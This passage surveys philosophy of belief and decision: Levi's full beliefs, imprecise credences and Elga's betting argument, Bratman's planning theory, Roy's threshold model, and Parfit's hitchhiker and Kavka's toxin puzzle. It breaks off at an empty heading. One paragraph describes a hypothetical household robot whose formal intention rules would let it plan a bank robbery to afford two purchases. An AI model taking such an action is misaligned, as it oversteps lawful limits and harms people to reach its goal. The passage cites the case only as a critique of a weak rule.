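*K* is the person's evidence, including background theories as well as observations. She needs *C* because evidence alone doesn't determine credences. John Maynard Keynes and Carnap hoped that logic would supply one rule for everybody, so that any two people with the same evidence ought to have the same credences. In *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, Levi (2007) argues that logic allows many rules, as Carnap came to accept. Carnap still thought of a mature person's rule as a permanent disposition, whereas Levi thinks of it as something she undertakes to follow and can revise for a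 good reason.

When a person adds a claim to her full beliefs, the rule that sets her credences based on those beliefs should give her the credences she already had conditional on that claim. This leads to the usual Bayesian updating, but only if she keeps the same rule. Her credences can therefore change coherently through a change in either her full beliefs or her rule. Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, thinks she should keep her rule, like her full beliefs, until she has a reason to question it.

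Jeffrey allowed a third kind of case, in which an experience changes someone's credences without making her certain of anything new. For example, a hazy glimpse of a car might raise her credence that it was red to 0.85. Levi treats this as a change of rule, and he distrusts it. If she can't say what in the experience changed her credence, she can't check whether the change was justified. If she can, she could add that information to her full beliefs and update in the usual way.

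Unlike Lance's accepted claims, a full belief needs no justification to the person who holds it. Olsson traces this idea to Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that genuine doubt requires a positive reason. Olsson uses the invasion of Iraq as an example. If George W. Bush and his advisers were certain that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, they did not have to justify this to themselves, though they arguably had to justify it to the public and the United Nations. On Lance's account, if they could not answer a reasonable challenge to the claim, they were not entitled to act on it, however certain they felt. Levi asks people to justify changes in their beliefs, so he has less to say about someone who should have doubted a belief and didn't.

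### Undertaking a commitment and living up to it

Suppose Jones fully believes that Bill is Joe's father, and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to fully believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law. But if he hasn't put the two facts together, he may be unable to say who Sue's father-in-law is. Levi says that when Jones works it out, his commitments stay the same and he comes closer to fulfilling them.

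No one lives up to all of these commitments, because people forget things, get upset and have limited powers of calculation. Levi compares the state a person is committed to with the equilibrium states in economists' theories of consumer demand. He values models of rational belief and desire as standards for improving behaviour, though he does not expect them to predict it very well. He thinks that people who fall short should look for training, therapy or devices to help them.

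The equation *B* = *C*(*K*) therefore gives the credences that Jones ought to have. To predict what he will do, an observer also has to know how closely his actual confidence matches them.

### Why a credence of 1 is not enough

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors suggested that Levi could do without a separate list of a person's full beliefs, because he could count every claim to which the person gives a credence of 1 as a full belief. Levi answers with the example of a statistician estimating the mean of a normal distribution. She knows that the mean is a real number, and she spreads her credence uniformly over all the real numbers.

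The real number line consists of infinitely many intervals of length 1, such as 0 to 1 and 1 to 2. A uniform distribution gives each interval the same credence. If that credence were 0.001, then 1,001 intervals would have a total credence above 1, and with any other positive credence, some number of intervals would also exceed 1. So each interval has a credence of 0, and the statistician has a credence of 1 that the mean is not in it. If she fully believed this about every interval, she would have ruled out every possible value of the mean while also fully believing that it has one.

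A critic could reject this uniform distribution because it breaks a rule that many statisticians accept. Under that rule, the credences of infinitely many mutually exclusive claims should add up to the credence that one of them is true. Here they add up to 0, although the statistician is certain that the mean lies in one of the intervals. But another of Levi's examples obeys the rule. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability that the first *n* tosses are all tails is 1/2^*n*, which gets as close to 0 as we like, so the probability that the game never ends is 0, but it still might never end. A person can therefore have a credence of 0 that the game will go on for ever without ruling it out. She also has a credence of 0 that the game will neither end nor go on for ever, but she does rule that out.

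### Two people and a coin

If we already know a person's credences, does it matter to her decisions what she fully believes? Suppose Ruth and Paul each have a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads on the next toss. Ruth fully believes that the coin is fair. Paul has no idea how biased it is, and spreads his credence uniformly over every possible chance of heads from 0 to 1. If the chance of heads is *θ*, the chance of *k* heads in a row is *θ*^*k*. Paul's credence in *k* heads in a row is the average of this over all values of *θ*, which is 1/(*k* + 1), as shown in the table.

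| | Ruth | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads on both of the first two tosses | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads on all of the first ten tosses | 1/1,024 | 1/11 |
| Heads on the eleventh toss, given ten heads | 1/2 | 11/12 |

The coin then lands heads ten times. Ruth's credence in heads on the next toss is still 1/2. Paul's is his initial credence in eleven heads in a row divided by his initial credence in ten, or (1/12) ÷ (1/11) = 11/12. Somebody offers them a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $3 on tails. Its expected value is −$1 for Ruth (0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $3) and about $0.67 for Paul ((11/12) × $1 − (1/12) × $3). If they care only about money, Paul should take the bet and Ruth should not.

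A Bayesian will reply that their credences were never the same. Before the first toss, Ruth and Paul already disagreed about the probability of two heads in a row. A bet that wins $5 on two heads and loses $2 otherwise would have been worth −$0.25 to her and about $0.33 to him. Their conditional credences differed too, and they could have shown this with a bet on the eleventh toss that would be called off unless the first ten landed heads. This reply seems right, because an observer who knew all of their credences could have worked out what each ought to do after ten heads without asking what either of them fully believed.

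Levi can agree, because under his own constraint a person's present credences determine what her rule prescribes for any serious possibility she adds to her full beliefs. But they do not determine whether she will keep the rule, and Ruth might revise it halfway through the tosses. Levi denies that this would necessarily be irrational.

Ruth also suggests a way to understand George. If he fully believes that his coin is fair, then 0.5 is the right credence for him after any number of heads. His mistake is keeping this belief, and his friends should ask him about it instead of his arithmetic.

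### Giving up a full belief

It is harder for the Bayesian to explain what happens when someone does give up a full belief. Suppose Clare, like Ruth, fully believes that the coin is fair, and that all of their credences are the same. After the ten heads, both stop taking its fairness for granted, and both now think that it is either fair or double-headed. Their earlier credences do not tell them how confident to be of heads. The usual formula for a conditional credence is

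Cr(heads | double-headed) = Cr(heads and double-headed) / Cr(double-headed)

and since each had a credence of 0 that the coin was double-headed, this comes to 0/0. Common sense supplies an answer of 1 here, but nothing in their credences says how probable a double-headed coin should now be.

On Levi's account, their confirmational commitments say. Suppose that for someone who doesn't take the coin's fairness for granted and hasn't yet seen any tosses, Ruth's rule prescribes a credence of 0.1 that it is double-headed, and Clare's prescribes 0.0001. Taking the ten heads into account, their credences that it is double-headed should be

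Ruth: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.99

Clare: 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.09

Ruth's credence in heads on the next toss should therefore be over 0.99, and Clare's about 0.55. Ruth should now take the bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $3 on tails, and Clare should refuse it. While they both fully believed the coin was fair, they had the same credences and, we can suppose, the same utilities, and they ought to have made the same choices. Only their rules differed, and this affected what they ought to do only after they gave up that belief.

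It is less clear why people should give up a full belief. Ten heads in a row are consistent with a fair coin, and while Ruth fully believes that the coin is fair, she sees no serious possibility that she is wrong. Olsson explains that Levi allows a person to give up a full belief if this makes room for a more informative view later. Ruth can therefore be certain of something and still recognise that she might have reason to change her mind. If she looked at the coin and saw heads on both sides, she would have contradictory full beliefs. Levi came to think that people retreat from contradictions by routine, since a person can't deliberate properly from contradictory premises.

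A Bayesian might hope to avoid Levi's two components by taking conditional credences as basic, as Bruno de Finetti did, instead of defining them by the formula. A person can then have credences conditional on a claim to which she gives a credence of 0. The statistician, for example, can have credences conditional on the mean's being between 0 and 1, but none conditional on its being a pair of numbers, because she has ruled that out. Levi concedes that this approach lets us work out a person's full beliefs from her credences, since she fully believes a claim exactly when she has no credences conditional on its negation. He still prefers to keep full beliefs separate, because they can be true or false, so a person risks error in adding one but not in adopting a credence.

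But this concession does not help with Ruth and Clare. Before they gave up their belief, a double-headed coin was not a serious possibility for either of them, so neither had any credences conditional on it. The Bayesian would also have to include credences conditional on claims that a person has ruled out. One way is to start from the credences that her rule prescribes for someone with the weakest possible full beliefs. As Levi notes, these credences determine the rest of the rule, given his constraint on adding beliefs. Ruth and Clare would then have had different credences all along, as Ruth and Paul did.

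This saves the claim that people with the same complete credences and the same utilities ought to do the same thing. But once a person's conditional credences cover what she has ruled out, we can no longer tell what she has ruled out by checking where those credences are undefined. The Bayesian has to record it separately, perhaps as the person's total evidence. The Bayesian then describes Ruth by the claims Ruth takes as certain and a rule for getting from such claims to credences, which is very close to describing her by *K* and *C*. The Bayesian can still deny that these are commitments, and treat the rule as a disposition to change one's credences in certain ways. If the Bayesian is right about Ruth's disposition, it can be used to predict how Ruth will bet after she gives up her belief that the coin is fair. Levi's rule specifies how Ruth has undertaken to bet, which she may fail to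 do.

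## What settles the choice when credences and utilities leave it open?

A rational person's credences and utilities sometimes permit more than one decision, although Kaplan's case against acceptance begins with the claim that they determine her decisions. Suppose somebody offers Sally, who cares only about money, a bet that loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it stays dry. If her credence in rain is exactly 0.6, the bet has an expected value of 0.6 × (−$10) + 0.4 × $15 = $0, the same as refusing it. The standard rule permits either, so she might toss a coin or do whatever she did last time. To predict her choice, an observer needs to know about the coin or the habit. But neither act is better in light of her credences and utilities, so nobody can criticise her for either choice.

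Any small improvement to one option breaks an exact tie, so if the prize goes up by a cent, Sally should take the bet. Bayesians can reasonably treat such ties as a minor exception, but many philosophers think that credences often leave a choice open even when one option improves by a cent.

### Credences that cover a range

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54%, seems arbitrary. A natural response is to have an imprecise credence, which covers a range such as 10% to 80%.

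This is different from having an exact credence and not knowing what it is. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, reserves "imprecise" for the credences of people who can't identify their exact credence. He calls a credence "indeterminate" if the person knows her own mind but has not ruled out all but one number. Elga's question is about indeterminate credences, though most philosophers call them imprecise.

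Suppose Sally's credence in rain covers the range from 10% to 80%. Elga offers her two bets, one right after the other. Bet A, the one above, loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. At a credence of *r* in rain, bet A is worth 15 − 25*r* dollars and bet B is worth 25*r* − 10.

| Credence in rain | Bet A | Bet B | Both bets |
|---|---|---|---|
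| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 40% | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| 60% | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

Someone with any single credence in rain should take at least one bet, because the bets' expected values always add up to $5, so at least one is positive. But Sally has a range of credences, and across that range the expected value of Bet A runs from $12.50 to −$5. Making Bet A pay $1 more whether or not it rains would only change this to between $13.50 and −$4. Her choice would therefore remain open, whereas an extra $1 would break a tie.

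The simplest rule for imprecise credences allows Sally to do whatever is best on at least one credence in her range. She can refuse bet A when it is offered, because it is worth −$5 at a credence of 80%, and then refuse bet B, because it is worth −$7.50 at a credence of 10%. If she refuses both, she gets nothing, although taking both would have given her $5 whatever the weather.

### Elga's case against imprecise credences

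Elga stipulates that Sally knows in advance which bets are coming, gets no new evidence about the rain, and doesn't change her opinion about it. He thinks it is plainly irrational for her to refuse both bets. He admits he has no further argument for this, and asks readers who disagree to imagine the case vividly. He then looks for a rule that would forbid her to refuse both without defeating the purpose of imprecise credences.

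Sally could act on the midpoint of her range, 45%. Bet A is then worth $3.75 and bet B $1.25, so she takes both. But she must also put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. If her evidence is too vague to support an exact credence, Elga doesn't see how it could support an exact price.

Alternatively, refusing bet A might narrow her range. Refusing makes sense only if her credence is at least 60%, so her range would shrink to 60–80%, and bet B would be worth at least $5. Elga objects that she has learned nothing about the weather. By the same reasoning, someone who could sensibly wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become more confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

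A third idea is that each refusal is rational on its own but the sequence of two refusals is not. In reply, Elga compares a case where Sally has already refused bet A when she is offered bet B with a case where she is offered only bet B. Taking bet B would have the same monetary consequences in both cases, and she cares only about money, so he thinks rationality can't require her to take it in one case and allow her to refuse it in the other. He makes the same objection to a rule that requires her, when she refuses bet A, to plan to take bet B.

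Elga concluded that perfectly rational agents always have precise credences, but two years later, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he conceded that one rule escapes his argument. Under this rule, Sally chooses the option with the highest minimum expected value across her range of credences, taking into account what she will do next. If she takes bet A, she will also take bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while bet A alone could have an expected value as low as −$5. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B, whose expected value could be as low as −$7.50, and end up with nothing. She can foresee this, so she takes bet A.

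The rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant, so Elga's conclusion depends partly on how bad this is. Others dispute his standard for a rational sequence of choices. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that his assumptions are too strong. Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that at least one model of imprecise credence can meet a slightly weaker standard.

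### Levi's two tests

Levi allows an agent to choose an act only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of the credences she permits herself to use. If several acts pass, she may apply a second test. He discusses one such test, security, which favours the act with the highest minimum expected utility.

In his example, one gamble wins $55 if a certain claim is true and loses $45 if it is false, and another does the reverse. The agent permits every credence in the claim from 0 to 1. The first gamble has a positive expected value at any credence above 45%, and the second at any credence below 55%. If she can choose either gamble or neither, doing nothing fails the first test, because at least one gamble is better at every credence. She must therefore gamble, even though doing nothing is the most secure option. But if only the first gamble is available, doing nothing passes the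 first test, because it is best at any credence below 45%, and she must choose it because it is more secure. The same is true if only the second gamble is available. Nobody with a precise credence could prefer doing nothing to each gamble on its own.

Levi considers the worry that such a person might turn down both gambles in succession and miss a certain profit. He replies that if she expects both offers, she should consider them together and take both. If Sally considers her two bets together, she has four options. Taking only bet A is best at credences below 40%, taking both is best between 40% and 60%, and taking only bet B is best above 60%. Refusing both is never best, so it fails the first test. Choosing among the other three by security, she takes both bets, because their minimum payoff is $5, compared with −$5 for bet A alone and −$7.50 for bet B alone.

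If Sally instead treats the bets as two separate decisions, refusing passes the first test and is the more secure option each time. Levi's rule therefore gives opposite results depending on how she divides up her choices. His reply also gives her no reason to take bet B once she has refused bet A. As Elga points out, Levi accepted that his theory can allow an agent to refuse both bets, and thought it too rigid to require the same probability for every decision.

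The second test goes beyond credences and utilities, but it isn't acceptance. Levi denies that an agent who chooses the secure option is being pessimistic about the probabilities. He holds that the test expresses a secondary part of her goals and values, which she applies after her beliefs have contributed all they can. Two people with the same range of credences and the same utilities for money might therefore differ in what they ought to do, because only one of them cares about security. A Bayesian could treat security as one more value to include in the utilities, but those utilities rate outcomes, such as winning $15, whereas security is a feature of acts and depends on the whole range of credences.

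### Choosing a credence to act on

*Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) explains and develops Sarah Moss's proposal that an agent with an imprecise credence has to act on one precise credence within it, the one she "identifies" with. Ordinary expected utility then applies. For example, if an agent named Sally identifies with a credence of 70%, bet A has an expected value of −$2.50 and bet B has one of $7.50, so she should refuse A and take B.

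Moss thinks people can sometimes change the credence they identify with, even without new evidence. In her example, your elderly mother must move in with either you or your sister, who lives in a distant city. You have no idea where she would be happier, but after agonising you conclude that it would be with you. A friend offers you 5,000 air miles for five local bus tickets, and you refuse because your mother would use the tickets. The next morning you have second thoughts. Another friend offers you six bus tickets for 5,000 air miles, and you refuse because you expect to use the miles to visit your sister. Making both trades would have gained you a bus ticket, but Moss thinks you just changed your mind, which isn't irrational. Sally's case is usually different, because people can rarely change their minds so quickly and easily.

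Moss doesn't say what identifying with a credence is. Lennertz argues that it means accepting, in Bratman's sense, that a claim has a certain probability. Like acceptance, identifying with a credence is partly voluntary and can vary with context and practical needs. Sally's choice then falls under the general principle that people may act in accordance with what they rationally accept, and not otherwise. The same principle covers a lawyer who takes her client's innocence as given in court, so imprecise credences need no special decision rule.

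Sally can't accept just any probability. Lennertz doubts that anyone could accept that they have a 95% chance of surviving without breathing, and he thinks it would usually be irrational for Sally to accept a 1% chance of rain, which is outside her range. But he thinks a hiker whose weather models put the chance of rain between 51.073% and 54.924% can reasonably accept 50% when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, if the difference won't matter.

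He also discusses a fan who knows that her evidence makes it either 99% or 1% likely that her team won last night, but can't work out which. She will receive $100 for guessing the result correctly, and she can first pay $20 to telephone a friend who knows it. Calling is worth $80. Guessing is worth $99 on either figure, because she would guess a win at 99% and a loss at 1%. So if she has to act on one of these two figures, she should not call, which seems absurd. Lennertz's solution, as with Amy and her package, is that the fan can accept a probability of 50%. A guess is then worth only $50, so she should call.

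Levi can get the same result without acceptance. He requires that if an agent permits two credences, she also permits every credence between them. Calling is best at any credence between 20% and 80%, so it passes his first test. The case therefore supports Lennertz's proposal only if Levi's requirement is wrong.

### Was the credence precise after all?

Someone might object that if Sally acts on 70%, then 70% is her credence. Moss considers a rival view on which people have only precise credences. When Moss would say that someone identifies with a new credence, on the rival view the person's credence has changed. She calls the difference between this view and her own "a distinction without a difference". Lennertz disagrees, because on his account, when Sally starts to act on another figure, her estimate of the weather still covers 10% to 80%, and only what she takes for granted in making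 a decision changes.

The two bets can't decide between these views, since a man with a precise credence of 70% would also refuse bet A and take bet B. But in another context, such as planning a picnic, Sally could go by 30% without having changed her opinion about the rain, and he could not. If she accepted 70% in every context, Lennertz could still say that her credence was imprecise, but the range would make no difference to what she did, and that claim would be open to Elga's objection to the midpoint rule.

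Some well-known choices seem to vary in this way. Lennertz discusses a case that Seamus Bradley adapted from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 90 marbles, 30 of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red more likely, but they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. No precise credence fits both preferences. On Lennertz's account, a person who dislikes unknown odds might accept a probability of 1/4 for blue in the first choice and 2/5 in the second. Red has a probability of 1/3, so she prefers red to blue (1/3 to 1/4) and "not red" to "not blue" (2/3 to 3/5).

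If Lennertz describes such an agent correctly, the probability she accepts is a third element, alongside her credences and utilities. Someone who knew only her range for blue, from 0 to 2/3, could not predict either choice. But this is not acceptance in Lance's sense. If a friend asks why she used 1/4 rather than 2/5, she can say only that she needed some figure and preferred a cautious one.

### Changing the accepted credence between the bets

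Bradley used the marble example to argue against Moss. If people can switch credences between two choices about marbles made in quick succession, Sally should be able to switch between bets A and B. Elga's stipulation that Sally's opinion doesn't change doesn't rule this out, because what she accepts can change while her opinion stays the same.

Lennertz replies that the context matters, not the time between the choices. A student can assume Newton's laws in a mechanics class at noon and Einstein's in a cosmology class at one, every day, but she should not switch in the middle of a problem. He thinks the two choices about marbles belong to different contexts, because the same dislike of unknown odds is a reason for a low estimate for blue in one and a high estimate in the other. Bets A and B are of the same kind, so changing the accepted credence between them would be fickle.

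But caution could affect Sally in the same way. She might accept a 70% chance of rain when considering bet A, which loses if it rains, and a 30% chance of rain when considering bet B, which loses if it stays dry. Each bet is then worth −$2.50, so she refuses both. If the marbles case involves two contexts, it is hard to see why Sally's should involve only one.

A clearer difference is that switching costs Sally $5 but costs the person betting on the marbles nothing if one draw decides both bets. Whether that person chooses red and then "not red", or blue and then "not blue", she is certain to win exactly one bet. This explains why Sally's refusals look worse, but Moss can't treat the loss as enough to make them irrational, because refusing both trades in Moss's own example leaves the agent a bus ticket worse off.

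Elga's comparison also creates a difficulty for Lennertz. If Sally has just refused bet A because she accepts a 70% chance of rain, she ought to take bet B. If nobody had offered her bet A, she could have accepted 30% and refused bet B. Her credences and the money at stake are the same in both situations. Lennertz can say that she is still in the middle of a single piece of reasoning, and that accepting a probability would be pointless if she abandoned it halfway. But she needed the 70% only to decide about bet A, and she has already done that. If she cares only about money, Elga can still ask what reason she has to keep it for bet B.

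## Do earlier intentions and plans change what an agent should do?

Sally could answer Elga if she had a plan. Suppose she refused bet A because she intended to take bet B. She has then already decided about bet B, and it's unclear why she should reopen the question. Similarly, Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons*, thinks a person who has an intention must either carry it out or deliberately give it up, even though the intention isn't a reason to act. This requirement stops her from drifting between options when her values don't settle the choice. But Broome also lets her give up an intention without a reason, so Sally could still change her mind and refuse both bets.

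In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans that people fill in over time and use in later reasoning. He holds that an intention is a distinct state of mind that can't be reduced to any combination of desires and beliefs.

### What intentions add to beliefs and desires

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) rejects the view that intending to do something is just having suitable desires and beliefs. On that view, a woman who intends to fly home on Sunday simply has desires and beliefs such as wanting to be home and believing that the flight will get her there. Bratman points out that intentions have to meet a standard that desires do not. He can want to play basketball today and want to finish his paper today, knowing that he can't do both, without being irrational, but it would be irrational for him to intend to do both.

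He also notes that people sometimes settle on one of several options they find equally attractive. Suppose two travellers like the bus and the cab equally and have the same beliefs about them, but one decides on the bus and the other on the cab. An observer who knew only their beliefs and desires could not predict which traveller would take the bus.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons for deciding in advance rather than waiting until the time comes. Deliberation takes time, and a person may have little of it when they have to act. People also need to coordinate with each other and with their own later actions. For example, his wife can arrange to meet his flight only if he has settled on one.

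Plans can guide later choices only if they are consistent and means-end coherent. A person's plans are consistent if she could carry them all out together, supposing her beliefs are true. They are means-end coherent if she fills in the steps towards what she intends by the time she needs them. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. He can't consistently plan to take the afternoon limousine because he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. He can still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. A Bayesian could make that choice with an ordinary decision table, but Bratman's earlier plans have determined which options are in it.

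Consistency alone is too weak a requirement on intentions. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot, Bobby, with enough money for food or cleaning equipment but not both. Under the paper's rule, which is weaker than Bratman's second demand, Bobby may not intend an act while believing that the conditions for it won't be met. Bobby can still intend to buy the food first and the equipment later if there is time to rob a bank in between. If robbery is the only way to make both purchases possible, the formal system may even imply that Bobby will commit it. Bratman's demand would at least expose the problem, because Bobby would have to settle on a way of getting the money.

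Sinhababu still defends the reductive view in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, which takes up Bratman's challenge to explain how intentions control conduct, persist, and feed into further reasoning. A defender can point out that once the traveller has told her husband which flight to meet, she believes he will be waiting, and this belief and her concern for him explain why she keeps to the plan. That seems right for many plans, but it works less well for someone who has just chosen the cab over the bus and hasn't yet acted on the choice. Bratman called his own 1984 argument against the reductive view only indirect, since it showed what a theory would look like if it treated intentions as separate from desires and beliefs.

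### When to reconsider

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given what one now knows. He saw no general reason to act on the intention if that view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this leaves out what an agent loses by reconsidering. Suppose a woman on her way to the theatre learns that a string quartet is playing nearby. If she stopped to think, she would conclude that the concert was worth 7 to her and the play 5. But if she would lose 3 by thinking it over and changing her arrangements, she does better to go to the play. If she would lose only 1, she should reconsider.

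A Bayesian can accept this by counting the drawbacks in her utilities. Bratman goes further because people rarely calculate whether to reconsider a plan. They rely on habits, which he judges by their long-term effects, including those on other people. For example, a friend will be more willing to arrange lunch with someone known for seldom cancelling. If the woman's habits are good, Bratman thinks it is reasonable for her to go on to the theatre without stopping to reconsider, even if reconsidering would have led to a better outcome this time.

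This is open to an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against judging acts by generally useful rules. Suppose a man keeps promises only because the practice has good results, and he can see that breaking his promise to someone who died on a desert island would have better results. Keeping it anyway looks like "rule-worship". Bratman avoids the problem by restricting his theory. The woman must reconsider if it is obvious to her that she would do better to, even allowing for the time and trouble involved, unless she has some reason to distrust her own judgment.

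An agent who always saw at once which option was best would have to drop any plan to do something worse, so her intentions could only settle ties between equally good options. Bratman's theory therefore shows how plans should guide people with limited time, as Sargent's argument did for beliefs, but it gives an ideal calculator little reason to keep a plan.

### Roy's threshold

Olivier Roy's *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents* formally models how plans narrow a decision. It represents a plan as a set of prizes, one of which the agent intends to get. The agent has a threshold *p* between 0 and 1. She drops every option that gives her a probability of less than *p* of getting one of those prizes, then takes the remaining option with the highest expected utility.

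Suppose a traveller intends to be home on Sunday night. Option X is to leave early for the airport, which gives her a 0.95 chance of catching her flight. Option Y is to have dinner with a friend first, which gives her a 0.5 chance. Catching the flight is worth 6.5 to her and missing it −3.5, and the dinner would add 6.5 in either case. Then

EU(X) = 0.95 × 6.5 + 0.05 × (−3.5) = 6

EU(Y) = 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 3 = 8

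With *p* = 0, she rules out nothing and stays for dinner, like any other agent who maximises expected utility. With *p* = 0.9, or any other threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.95, she rules out dinner and leaves early. A threshold above 0.95 would leave her with no options. Roy's agents never face this problem, because he lets them choose from every possible lottery over the prizes, including one that is certain to give them what they intend.

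Two travellers with thresholds of 0.9 and 0 can have the same credences, utilities and plan, and differ only in how firmly they hold to the plan. An observer who ignored this difference would expect both to stay for dinner. The first traveller may still be wrong to leave, since leaving has 2 units less expected utility than staying. If she has already worked out both expected utilities, the threshold can't save her any more effort, and on Bratman's view she should probably reconsider. Her choice is easier to defend if she never did the calculation and dismissed the dinner as soon as she saw that it would put the flight at risk.

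A Bayesian might try to get the same result by rewriting the agent's preferences. If every option below the threshold moves to the bottom of her ranking, so that the dinner is worth 0 instead of 8, an ordinary maximiser will also leave early. Roy rejects this because the maximiser would still have to choose from the full set of options, which the plan was supposed to spare her. This is a good objection to the rewritten ranking as an account of how she decides, but the ranking could still be used to summarise her choices.

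Roy also suggests that an agent can group her options by how they would achieve the plan. The traveller might put every option likely to get her home by air in one group and every option likely to get her home by train in another, then compare the two groups. If the threshold for "likely" is above 1/2, no option can fall into both. Roy leaves open how she could easily rank the groups consistently with her preferences among the options.

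Oddly, an option must reach Roy's threshold in every state of the world that the agent allows for, however improbable. Suppose a taxi is certain to get the traveller to her flight unless the police have closed a bridge, and her credence that they have is 0.001, so her overall chance of catching the flight is 0.999. If her table has a column for the closed bridge, the taxi gives her no chance in that column and she drops it at any threshold above 0, but if the table has no such column, the taxi remains an option. Jeffrey's averages made it harmless to leave the sniper out of the skater's table, but they don't help here, because Roy's threshold doesn't depend on how likely each state is.

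*Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) uses overall probabilities instead. In its example, a robot can open a gate for a human user with a switch that works 70% of the time. If the robot has promised at least a 0.9 chance that the gate will open, one attempt is not enough, but two give a chance of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Among the policies that meet the promise, the robot picks the one with the highest expected reward. If both attempts fail, the gate stays shut but the robot has kept its commitment. Durfee and Singh also object that a promise to pursue a goal unless something better comes along would be worthless to the user. This is a fair objection to promises that work like Davidson's interim reports.

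### The hitchhiker

A plan can also matter because somebody else responds to it before the time comes to act. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert. He offers the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, but he can pay it only when they arrive. He never does what he believes will be worse for him, and paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he won't pay. Because he can't lie convincingly, the driver can see this and leaves him in the desert. He can't get the ride by deciding to pay, because he can't decide to do something that he knows he won't do.

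In a later version, the driver is a near-perfect predictor who will save a dying hitchhiker only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 in the city. Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000. If she is the sort of person who would pay, she ends up with the equivalent of $999,000, and if she isn't, she dies. But once she is at the cash machine, paying only costs her $1,000, so causal decision theorists recommend keeping the money. According to Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an agent who follows their theory "dies in the desert" because the driver predicts that she won't pay.

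Even if the driver reads people correctly only 60% of the time, being someone who would pay is worth 0.6 × $999,000 = $599,400, compared with 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $400,000 for being someone who would not.

Parfit concludes that, on the theory that each person should do whatever is best for himself, the stranded man should make himself trustworthy if he can, but it is still irrational for him to pay later. To show that this is coherent, Parfit describes a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. A good reason to acquire a disposition doesn't always justify the acts that come from it. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". The driver needs to know the stranded man's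 disposition to predict whether he will be paid, but on this theory the disposition doesn't justify paying.

Many people would pay simply because they would feel bad about breaking their word. If breaking her word would make the hitchhiker feel as bad as losing $5,000, then paying is better for her even after she reaches the city, and causal decision theorists will recommend it. Her utilities differ from those of Parfit's stranded man. The case is harder if the hitchhiker cares only about money and survival.

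### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a choice where utilities of this kind can't help. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You are then free to change your mind.

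If the money is worth 100 to you and the illness −1, intending to drink and then drinking is worth 99. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could intend to drink. Kavka rules out hypnosis and outside incentives, such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink. He also assumes that you don't take pride in never releasing yourself from a promise to yourself. He concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that depend on reasons for the act. You have excellent reasons to intend to drink but none to drink, so you can't form the intention just because it would earn you the money.

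The philosopher Edward McClennen thinks you should be a "resolute" chooser, who plans at midnight to drink the toxin and sticks to that plan in the afternoon. Bratman discusses McClennen's version of the puzzle, in which the machine also tests whether you are capable of carrying out the plan. McClennen argues that people with a policy of sticking to such plans get the million, so the policy is justified, and so is drinking the toxin. He adds that Bratman ought to agree, because Bratman values plans for helping people coordinate, and you have to coordinate with the person you will be tomorrow afternoon.

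Bratman accepts that coordination can justify a habit of sticking to plans. But his theory doesn't protect your plan to drink the toxin, because in the afternoon it will be obvious to you that drinking can only do harm. To drink because the policy is a good one would be rule-worship. However, he thinks McClennen may be right about how to design a planning machine. The designer can choose whichever strategy works best in the long run, so she may build in resolute choice without ever having to justify drinking the toxin to herself.

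McClennen's and Bratman's agents can have the same credences and utilities, and each can announce at midnight that she will drink. They differ in their rules for when a commitment should override a fresh calculation. McClennen's agent gets the million and a day of illness, while Bratman's gets neither. This is a strong argument for wanting to be resolute, but Parfit's robber case shows why it does not prove that drinking is rational.

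### Choosing a policy instead of an act

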